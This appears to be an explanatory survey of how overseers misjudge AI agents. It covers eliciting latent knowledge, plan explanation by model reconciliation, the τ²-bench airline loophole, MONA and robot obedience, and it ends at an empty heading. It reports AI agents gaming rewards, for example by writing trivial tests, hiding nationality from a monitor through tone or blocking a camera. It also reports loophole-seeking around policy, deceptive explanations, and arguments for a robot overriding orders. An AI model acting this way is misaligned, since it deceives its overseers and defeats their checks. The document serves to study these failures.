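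To infer a rater's values from their ratings, developers need to know which features matter, how strongly each one is actually present in every possible outcome, and how strongly the rater believes it is present in everything they see. Developers then only have to infer how much the rater cares about each feature, and they may already know some constraints on the rater's likes and dislikes.

Suppose a rater gives a piece of code 2 points for being valid, without noticing that it contains a vulnerability. If the rater has not recognized a vulnerability in any other code either, developers can't tell from the ratings how bad the rater considers vulnerabilities, or even whether the rater dislikes them. But suppose the rater does spot a vulnerability in a second piece of valid code and scores that code −6. Since validity is worth 2, the vulnerability must be worth −8. Developers who know that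 the first piece also has a vulnerability can then correct its score from 2 to −6, even though the rater missed it.

In general, the ratings determine all the values if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features the rater believed were present in the things they rated. Raters may therefore make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes recognize each kind of flaw that can occur.

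The difficulty is that developers who already knew which code was vulnerable could tell the rater. Lang and Forré address this by using a substitute belief model that *covers* the true one, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the true one allows. The substitute leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true model. If it leaves none, developers can recover the true values without learning which features the rater uses.

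Lang and Forré illustrate the drawback with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below and can't tell an upper square from a lower one. A substitute model that lets mirror-image positions have different values leaves some values undetermined, because a bonus for one position and an equal penalty for its mirror image cancel out in every rating. Adding the assumption that the rater values mirror images equally removes the ambiguity. But there is no such guarantee if the substitute fails to cover the true model, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximately correct models to future work.

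For practical use, they suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a very capable AI model. A second model would have to miss whatever the rater misses. It might be the capable model told to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. The suggestion also depends on the capable model representing the truth about its work in a usable form, which is close to the problem such methods are meant to solve.

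### Reporting what the rater would believe

Another approach is to ask the AI what happened. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. The predictor may have information about the tampering, so the developers train it to answer questions about what is really happening. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor has inferred about the world, or a *human simulator*, which reports what a person looking at the same evidence would believe.

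Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and raters mark its answers to 1,000 questions about whether the diamond is safe. In 970 cases the raters know the truth. In the other 30, a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the raters think it is still there. The direct translator, which reports what the AI knows, gives 970 answers that the raters accept. The human simulator, which reports what the raters would believe, gives 1,000. Training that rewards accepted answers therefore favors the simulator, because the raters reject the translator's 30 true reports of theft. Each step in this argument can fail.

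The argument depends on training questions that the raters get wrong. Developers could try to use only situations that people fully understand, but then both systems score equally well. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains, the AI would have no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this tie, proving that no training method that depends only on feedback about an agent's behavior can guarantee an honest agent, even if all of the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open which of the two systems training would usually produce.

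The mistakes also have to be predictable. If the raters had erred at random in those 30 cases, a simulator couldn't have predicted when to give the wrong answer and would have gained nothing, much as a model can't learn to exploit a verifier's random errors. The picture trick is predictable because it fools people every time. Friedl and colleagues also prove that every "robustly capable" agent will simulate an evaluator whose mistakes it can learn. But they define such an agent as one that does as well as possible under any change to its environment, a standard that real systems fall well short of. An agent must reproduce a mistaken evaluator's mistakes to always get the best possible score from it, so the theorem follows almost directly from the definition.

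Whether training finds the simulator also depends on how hard each system is to learn. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. For a model that already represents whether the diamond is there, reporting that might be easier than working out what people would conclude from a video. But *ELK prize results*, in which Christiano's Alignment Research Center assesses proposed solutions, describes possible cases where the simulator is much simpler and faster. One proposal was to reward answers that are harder to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a simulator's answers would vary less. A simulator could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then reporting that.

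Experimental evidence on simplicity is mixed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. The strong model copied some of its teacher's errors but avoided others, whereas a perfect simulator of the teacher would have copied them all. Harris and colleagues suggest that a model is most likely to copy errors that follow a simple rule, such as rewarding agreement with the user, because one habit then earns a lot of reward.

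### Do trained models do this?

Harris and colleagues tested that example on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A simulated user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting a wrong answer earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Training on this faulty reward barely changed the model's rate of false agreement, which was 47.4% before and 47.9% after.

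This is weak evidence against the human-simulator argument, because the experiment is closer to the case of a tie than to the one where mistaken raters favor the simulator. If the evaluators' suggestibility was spread evenly over that range, agreeing with a wrong user earned 1 point on average, the same as contradicting one. The model couldn't tell which kind of evaluator it faced, so training gave it no incentive to change.

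In another version, Harris and colleagues told the model how suggestible the evaluator was. Agreeing with a wrong user was now rewarded only when the description said the evaluator was suggestible enough. When they tested the model with a description of a completely unsuggestible evaluator, which it hadn't seen in training, false agreement fell to 21.6%. The results varied widely because the model learned to use the description in six of the nine training runs but not in the other three. False agreement rose again with descriptions of more suggestible evaluators. Even a small model can therefore learn to fit its answers to what an evaluator would accept, which is the ability a human simulator needs. Here that ability made the answers more accurate, because the developers could describe an evaluator who wasn't fooled.

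That result doesn't carry over easily to the diamond, because the model could do the addition itself and its developers could check every answer. A model that had never been rewarded for contradicting a mistaken rater about a hidden theft might respond to a description of an ideal rater by reporting the truth, or by reporting only what a more careful person would conclude from the same video.

More direct evidence from real people comes from a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which Lang and Forré cite. In that study, models trained with RLHF misled people who had limited time or skill to check answers and programs into thinking the work was better than it was. This fits deceptive inflation, and it shows that training can make work look better to people without improving it as much. But a model can become more convincing without calculating what its raters believe. There is less evidence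 for overjustification, mainly the theorem and the simulated raters in the installation tasks. A test with real agents would have to measure how much useful work they give up to leave a reassuring record, and compare raters who see only the log with raters who see everything.

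## Explaining a plan to an observer with a different model of the task

An observer who sees everything an agent does can still misjudge it if they are wrong about its abilities or surroundings. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues study this problem in automated planning, where a program looks for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that may topple over unless it tucks in its arm and lowers its torso before driving. A person who doesn't know this thinks the robot is wasting time when it folds itself up before carrying a block to another spot.

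### Two models of the same task

A planning model lists the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, some effects, and *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can happen. Call the robot's model M_R and the human's idea of it M_H. The cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite if it doesn't. C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot's best plan is *inexplicable* when

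C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), yet C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

The human thinks there is a more efficient plan than the robot's, but the robot knows of none. If the robot's model is accurate, this disagreement is a special case of what leads an evaluator to punish the right decision.

Suppose each of Fetch's actions costs 1. Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down, which costs 4. The human expects the same plan without tucking the arm, which costs 3. The human doesn't know that driving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

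A robot in this position can do what the observer expects, as long as that works, and accept the extra effort. Planning researchers call this *explicable planning*. It wouldn't work for the three-step plan, which would topple the robot. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) describes a rescue robot whose commander has an outdated map of a damaged building. The commander wrongly thinks that fire blocks a passage on the robot's best route and that a blocked passage on another route is clear. The robot could take a third route, which they both know contains movable rubble, and clear the rubble on the way. This plan needs no explanation because it works on both maps. But it isn't the best plan on either map, so the commander may still think the robot chose badly.

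The alternative is to keep the best plan and change the human's model until the plan is optimal in that model too. Chakraborti and colleagues call this *model reconciliation*. In the rescue example, the robot would take its best route and tell the commander about the two passages.

### Finding the smallest sufficient explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *complete* if the plan is optimal in the human's updated model. An explanation that covers every difference between the planner's model and the human's is always complete, but it may include far more than the human needs.

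To find the shortest complete explanation, the program starts from the human's model and changes one fact at a time to match the robot's model. After each change, it finds the optimal plan in the new model and compares it with the robot's plan. It tries all single changes before any pairs, and all pairs before any sets of three. The table shows every combination for Fetch.

| What the human learns | Cost of the cheapest plan in the human's model | Does the robot's plan look optimal? |
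|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| Driving requires a tucked arm | 4 | Yes |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | 4 | No, it seems to fail |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | 3 | No, it costs 4 |
| Driving requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso | 5 | No, it seems to fail |
| Driving requires a tucked arm, and tucking lowers the torso | 4 | Yes |
| Driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | 4 | Yes |
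| All three facts | 4 | Yes |

The fact that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the plan. The fact about the lowered torso is also true, but on its own it makes the plan look worse, because the human still believes that tucking leaves the torso up and so expects the robot to get stuck.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the human learns more. Suppose the robot has explained the tucked arm, and the human later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso. The human then expects a five-step plan with separate steps for the arm and the torso, and the robot's plan seems to fail. An explanation is *monotonic* if no further true fact about the differences can undo it. The paper's example consists of two facts: driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it. As the table shows, the human could learn about the tucked arm instead of the lowered torso requirement,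 so more than one explanation may be the shortest monotonic one.

The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's full model. It looks for the largest set of facts the robot can leave out, where the plan stays optimal whether the robot leaves out the whole set or any part of it. Fetch can leave out either requirement for driving, but not both, and it can't leave out the effect of tucking, so it has to explain two facts.

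These searches are slow because every combination of differences is a new planning problem, and each additional difference doubles the number of combinations. On four block-stacking problems, finding the shortest complete explanation took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. In that domain and one about planetary rovers, one to three facts out of ten were enough. In a third domain, about logistics, the robot had to explain at least four of the five differences.

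Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a quicker search that replaces the test for optimality with simpler checks. On two of the logistics problems it returned incomplete explanations, with three facts where the shortest complete explanation has five. For some systems, an exact test isn't available. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that optimal planning is undecidable for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

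### Testing the explanations on people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas with a mock rescue operation in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In the first part, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Those who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal tended to mark every difference. Those who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the shortest complete explanation. Participants were more confident that such map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written notes, some of which compared the route with its alternatives.

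In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route on a map that might be out of date, and had to say whether it was the best route or merely a workable one. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, 5 for requesting an explanation, and none for skipping a map. The rules also set a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route, though none of the routes were impossible. The explanations contained the shortest complete set of differences, all the differences, or only those about actions in the plan. Explanations of the last kind guarantee that a route works, but not that it is the best.

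People who asked for an explanation mostly went on to give the right answer. Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. They asked for explanations less often when the route was already the best one on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time. (The paper bases these rates on 447 cases, although 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324.)

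The scoring encouraged people to ask. Someone who answers at once and is right with probability p earns 50p − 20(1 − p), or 70p − 20, on average. Asking first and then answering correctly earns 45. If the explanation removes all doubt, anyone less than about 93% sure does better by asking, even without the threatened penalty. People may also fail to find the best route on a map, although the theory assumes they plan as well as the robot.

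The accuracy results cover only people who had asked for an explanation, so they don't show how well the same people would have judged without one. When the explanation was complete, the right answer was always that the route was optimal, so a participant who believed whatever the robot showed them would have done well. The explanations about actions in the plan are a better check, because on several maps they couldn't prove that the route was optimal, and participants still mostly gave the right answer. But all the explanations were true, so nobody had to spot a false one.

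### Trading extra cost against a longer explanation

A robot can also compromise between an expected plan and a long explanation. The method in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) chooses the plan and explanation together, by minimizing

number of facts explained + α × extra cost of the plan.

The extra cost is measured against the robot's best plan, and the chosen plan must be optimal in the human's updated model. The designer sets α. If α is zero, the robot chooses the plan that takes the least explaining, and if it is high enough, the robot follows its own best plan and explains as much as necessary. In one demonstration, a low α makes the robot clear a blocked corridor and explain one change to the map, while a high α makes it use a newly opened passage and explain three changes. Clearing the corridor still requires some explanation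 because the route the commander expects no longer exists.

The 2018 study used plans of all three kinds, and the table gives their average costs.

| Plan | Facts in the shortest explanation | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Plan the human expects | 0 | 16 |

If a single problem offered these three options, the scores would be 2.5 for the robot's best plan, 1 + 3α for the compromise and 10.5α for the expected plan. The lowest score wins, so the expected plan would be chosen if α were below about 0.13, the compromise between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan above that. Avoiding explanations would nearly triple the cost of the plan. An agent that raters penalize for surprising them may learn to choose the expected plan despite its higher cost, much as the agent in the NumPy example learned to produce a long log.

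The formula counts only the burden on the robot, and Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the effort of understanding an explanation. They suggest learning α from each person's behavior. One setting wouldn't suit everybody, because some participants in the study asked for explanations of surprising plans nearly every time and others seldom did.

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan and colleagues treat explanations as actions within the plan. A robot can then explain itself partly through ordinary actions, such as demonstrating a skill instead of describing it. They prove that finding a plan that works in both the robot's model and the observer's, together with any explanation it needs, is in the same complexity class as ordinary planning. The plan need not be optimal in either model.

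### When the robot is wrong or the human's model is unknown

Model reconciliation in its original form always moves the human's model towards the robot's, and the search for an explanation does not determine whose model is right. Suppose the rescue robot's sensor wrongly reports rubble in a clear passage, and the commander asks why the robot is taking a detour. The robot explains that the passage is blocked, the commander accepts this, and the detour now looks optimal to both of them. The explanation has led the commander to drop a justified objection.

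One remedy is to let the human refuse a correction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes RADAR, a program that helps a fire commander make plans. In one example, RADAR suggests alerting the fire chief before deploying rescuers or large fire engines, and explains that both deployments require the alert. The commander agrees about the rescuers but not about the engines. RADAR then changes its own model and produces a new plan, which helps only if the commander is right about the engines.

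The original method also requires the robot to know what the human believes. If Fetch's observer already knew that driving requires a lowered torso, and the robot didn't realize this, telling the observer about the tucked arm would make the plan appear to fail. A monotonic explanation avoids that problem, but it can still fail when the observer has a false belief the robot hasn't anticipated. An observer who thinks Fetch folds itself up automatically whenever it lifts a block could accept all three facts and still consider the separate tucking step unnecessary.

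### Language models as go-betweens

Recent work uses language models to relax both assumptions. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which neither side has to start with the correct model. When the human objects, or does something the robot didn't expect, a language model works out from the human's words which side is missing a fact. The robot then updates its own model or explains the fact to the human. The proposed experiment, about preparing a dinner party, gives each side true but incomplete facts, so it would leave out cases where the two sides contradict each other and one is wrong.

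*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, that doesn't need a full model of the user. When a user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model compares the question with the objects the robot knows, the objects it currently detects and the preconditions of its actions. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system overwrites the robot's belief on the assumption that the user is right.

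Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, three times each. It was right every time about whether the robot had detected an object, but only 79% of the time about unmet preconditions. Many of these errors came from obscure names in the robot's database, such as "ikea_bagganas" for a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as an Ikea bag. Adding a short dictionary raised the figure to 92%. The researchers haven't yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful.

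The human's goals may also be unknown. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models the robot's and the human's versions of a planning task, the plan the human expected, and only some of the human's goals, and had them infer the rest. None of the models asked a question unprompted, though the prompts asked directly for the goals. The best of these fairly small models, Qwen3.5-27B, named all the hidden goals and no wrong ones in 15% to 56% of cases, depending on the domain.

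Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, and another language model with access to the goals answered them. In a block-stacking domain, this raised the success rate of Gemma-4-26B from 18% to 55%. Qwen improved there too, but got slightly worse in two of the five domains. The model that played the human often just listed the goals, and sometimes gave incorrect information. A real user might not be able to list their goals so neatly, so these results are weak evidence of how much questions would help in practice.

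### Explanations that are false but persuasive

A false explanation can make a plan look optimal. Suppose Fetch tells its observer that putting a block down requires a tucked arm. This is false, but in the observer's updated model the optimal plans now have a cost of 4, and the robot's plan is one of them. The false explanation is as short as the true one and passes the same test. But an observer who believed it might topple the robot by driving it with its arm out, planning to tuck the arm on arrival.

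The 2017 search excludes such explanations only because it requires every change to match the robot's model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. Developers can enforce the restriction when the robot's model is written in a planning language, as a list of facts and preconditions. A language-model agent usually has no comparable list to check its explanations against.

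A false explanation can also be shorter than any true one. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer who takes a roundabout route because of rubble in several places, and a teammate who asks why. A true explanation would have to list all the rubble, but the rescuer could satisfy the teammate by falsely saying that a certain door is blocked. Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online about this and similar deceptions. About 60% of those who imagined telling the lie to a robot approved of it. When the question added that the teammate would probably find out, approval held up only if the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, people judged deception of a human much the same whether a person or a robot did the deceiving.

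The survey described a lie that was sure to work and help the team. Sreedharan and colleagues warn in their book that a robot may be mistaken about the situation, so a lie meant to help could do harm. They add that people may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. They also suggest that even a true minimal explanation could count as a lie by omission, since it may rely on the human's remaining false beliefs. Fetch's one-fact explanation relies on them, because it works only while the observer doesn't know about the lowered torso.

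False explanations persuade people. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,192 people rated news headlines before and after reading explanations by GPT-3, an early language model. Some explanations argued that a true headline was false or that a false one was true. These were more convincing than the honest explanations and could strengthen belief in misinformation. The participants judged headlines rather than plans, but like the rescue commander, they relied on a system for facts they hadn't checked.

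Newer systems also adapt their explanations to the user. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) presents COMPASS, which tailors explanations of plans to a user's estimated mental state, and *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models track what users misunderstand about them. The same information could make a false explanation more persuasive. False explanations can sometimes be detected. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, altered explanations of how a program had classified texts and found that the altered versions could fool people. Machine-learning methods caught even minor alterations with more than 80% accuracy, but only with enough knowledge of the subject, which people asking for an explanation often lack.

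## Effective plans that overseers may be right to reject

An overseer can understand an agent's plan, agree that it will work, and still have good reason to reject it or give it a low score. The plan may follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, or the overseer may be unable to distinguish it from a harmful plan.

### Changing a ticket that can't be changed

τ²-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, tests AI agents in customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while following a written company policy. In the airline part, the policy says that passengers can't modify basic economy flights, so the answer key calls for a refusal when a customer asks to change one.

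In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to change the flight anyway. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes the model's reasoning, which relied on another clause in the policy: "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The model decided to upgrade the customer's cabin, at the customer's expense, and then change the flight, since the policy allows changes to other classes of ticket. It failed the task. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, benchmarks in this family compare the state of the environment at the end of the conversation with a target state, so a changed booking counts as wrong whatever the reason.

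Anthropic described this behavior in two ways. The announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it failed only because nobody had anticipated it, but adds that in other contexts a clever way around a constraint could count as reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical report on the same model, describes the model as exploiting loopholes to reach "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". It also reports that the model canceled a ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. The model wrote "This is heartbreaking" in its reasoning about a simulated customer who had to reschedule after a death in the family.

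The announcement was meant to sell the model, which may explain its warmer tone, but the two descriptions don't contradict each other. Each step followed the wording of the policy, and together the steps got the customer something the policy seems to rule out.

Whether that harms the airline depends on why it has the rule. Suppose basic economy costs $150 and economy costs $200. A hundred passengers would pay the extra $50 in case their plans change, although only ten of them will need to change. If basic economy tickets really are fixed, all 100 buy economy and the airline collects $20,000. If passengers know they can upgrade later, all 100 buy basic economy, ten of them pay the extra $50 when they need it, and the airline collects $15,500. The upgrade then defeats the rule even though everyone who changes a flight pays the full economy fare. But if the airline only wants to stop people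 from changing cheap tickets for free, the upgrade does no harm. (The system card mentions that the model could also downgrade the customer again afterwards. If the airline refunded the $50, that would defeat the rule for either purpose.)

The wording doesn't settle the matter either, because the clause about cabins is ambiguous, as *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) points out. It may mean only that a passenger can change cabin without having to change flights, or it may mean that a passenger can change cabin only if the flights stay the same. The paper examines an airline task with the same two clauses, in which the customer is willing to upgrade if the agent tells him that his ticket is basic economy. The answer key accepts an upgrade followed by a flight change. Three models found this sequence, but their responses differed on whether the policy allowed it. GPT-5 and a Mistral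 model described the upgrade as necessary for the change, while Kimi-K2-Thinking declined on the grounds that the ban still applied.

Other reviews found similar problems in the original τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page describes a cleaned version that keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that broke the policy, for example because they included cancellations that the policy forbids. An answer key with such errors is weak evidence of what the airline would want.

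Anthropic wrote its own corrected version of the airline tasks in τ²-bench and submitted the fixes to the benchmark's authors.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

Opus 4.5 is level with Sonnet 4.5 on the original tasks and more than 10 points ahead on the corrected ones. The corrections also dealt with problems unrelated to the loopholes, so the table doesn't show how many points Opus 4.5 lost because of the loopholes. Anthropic was also deciding which of its own model's answers should count, although all three models in the table are Anthropic's.

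Anthropic also tried a more explicit policy, which said that the aim was to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct ones, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This suggests that it had been trying to stay within the policy rather than help the customer regardless of the rules, but it doesn't show that the model had read the original policy correctly. Anthropic advises companies to write policies precisely enough to close such gaps, and recommends against using these airline tasks to measure how well a model follows policy.

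### Who decides what a rule is for

Whether a strategy is sound depends on the goal the evaluator is supposed to serve, as with the courier's delivery deadline. The upgrade is better for the customer, but a refusal may be better for the airline. Because a customer service agent works for the airline, the airline is entitled to decide what its rule is for, and neither the customer nor the company that built the model can decide that for it.

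The airline in τ²-bench is fictional, so its intentions are those of the people who wrote its policy, and they may well have wanted the agent to refuse. But the agent saw only the text. In that respect, its failure resembles that of a coding agent whose patch fails because the tests require a function name that the task doesn't mention. The comparison is not quite fair to the benchmark, because the purpose of a rule is easier to guess than a function name. A careful employee would at least suspect that a ban on changing flights should still apply to someone who upgrades only to get around it.

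The fairest verdict is probably that the model made a defensible choice under an unclear rule, and that the test had no good way to score it. Graders would have to treat the purpose either as obvious, and fail the model, or as irrelevant, and pass it.

### Training an agent only on steps its overseer can foresee

At a real airline, someone could explain the rule to the agent. It is harder to help an overseer who can't follow what the agent is doing. For such cases, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method that deliberately gives up some good plans.

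Ordinary reinforcement learning values a step by

immediate reward + expected later rewards,

while MONA values it by

immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much a step will help, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer at the time.

Suppose step A leads to later rewards of 10 on average and step B to 6. An overseer who understands the purpose of B but not of A might expect 6 from B and only 2 from A. Ordinary training teaches the agent to take A, while MONA teaches it to take B. If the 10 reflects real success, MONA has steered the agent away from a sound strategy that was worth 4 more points on average. But if A earns its 10 by disabling a sensor, MONA has prevented reward hacking, even though the overseer never worked out what A was for.

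Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and then for each test its code passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the reward for passing the tests no longer influenced how the model wrote them, and its program sorted the list correctly. The MONA model earned less training reward than the other model but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

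In another setting, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that used it. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality.

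The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than the identical finances of a Welsh one. This plan worked if judged by the rewards alone, but the designers wanted loan decisions that ignored nationality, so they had good reason to reject it and accept the lower score.

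The third setting is a small grid in which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the original contrast from the published data and added an overseer that had to learn from examples what to approve of.

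| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The perfect approval came from a program that had already solved the task in the intended way. The learned overseer is more realistic, but the agent mostly failed with it. Short training may explain part of the loss, since Heath used at most 3,072 steps and the original experiment used about a million. Heath also warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the 0% in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

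### What MONA gives up

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best return still possible after each step, the agent loses none. If the approval equals the return that a human expert would get by taking over after that step, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better because it may pick a better step. MONA therefore doesn't limit an agent to imitating people. But they say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA, because its value surprised human experts.

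If the overseer could see how a step turned out before approving it, it could recognize a good step that it hadn't expected to work, but the agent could also be rewarded for bad steps that produced good-looking results, so MONA has to withhold those results. When Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this on the loan task, basing approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary, the cheating came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered that model.

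The overseer could also delegate the judgment to better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. This would allow more strategies, but traders in the market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designers would object. Or the agent could explain each step before the overseer judges it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations can make it easier for the agent to win approval for a single bad step, and MONA doesn't prevent single bad steps in any case. In the programming task, for instance, the agent could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected output.

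In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. They recommended it for later systems, or for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. In 2026, several reports described AI agents that had worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### When a robot should disobey

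MONA restricts what an agent learns. A related question is whether an agent should obey an order it believes is a mistake. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analyze this with a model in which a human knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot shares the human's goal but has to infer it from the orders.

As in Lang and Forré's model of raters, an action's value to the human is a weighted sum of its features. The human orders each action with probability proportional to e^(value/β), where a higher β means more mistakes. If one action is worth 2, another is worth 0, and β is 2, the human orders the better action with probability e / (e + 1), or about 73%. A robot that always obeys earns 1.46 on average, while one that has learned what the human wants earns 2.

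Milli and colleagues call the difference, here 0.54, the robot's *autonomy advantage*. They prove that the advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model of the human and makes the best use of the orders. Such a robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from the orders.

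The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a delivery robot's model includes speed but not noise. The human usually orders the faster of two routes, so the robot learns that they value speed. One night the human orders the slow route because a baby is asleep near the fast one. The fast route is worth 1 point to the human for its speed, and the slow route is worth 3 for its quiet. The robot can't represent quiet, so it treats the order as a mistake and takes the fast route, leaving the human 2 points worse off. Here the human evaluator has the better model, and the robot is confident because it doesn't know that its model leaves out noise.

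In simulations with ten features, robots that were missing some of them obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still eventually did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. A wrong estimate of how often the human makes mistakes can matter less. If the robot acts on the preferences that make the past orders most likely, this error multiplies all its estimated feature weights by the same number and leaves its choices unchanged.

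That kind of robot can also check its own model. When it has seen only one order, it should agree with that order, because some set of preferences will nearly always make it the best choice. Milli and colleagues had the robot obey for the first ten rounds while it worked out whether it would have agreed with each order considered on its own. If it would have disagreed too often, it concluded that its model was missing something and kept obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't.

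The analysis assumes that human mistakes are random, though Milli and colleagues acknowledge that they are not. A person with a consistent false belief, such as the dispatcher who thinks the bridge is nearly always open, would give orders that look like a preference for bridges. A robot that learned from those orders could adopt the same false belief. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

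### When rejecting a working plan is reasonable

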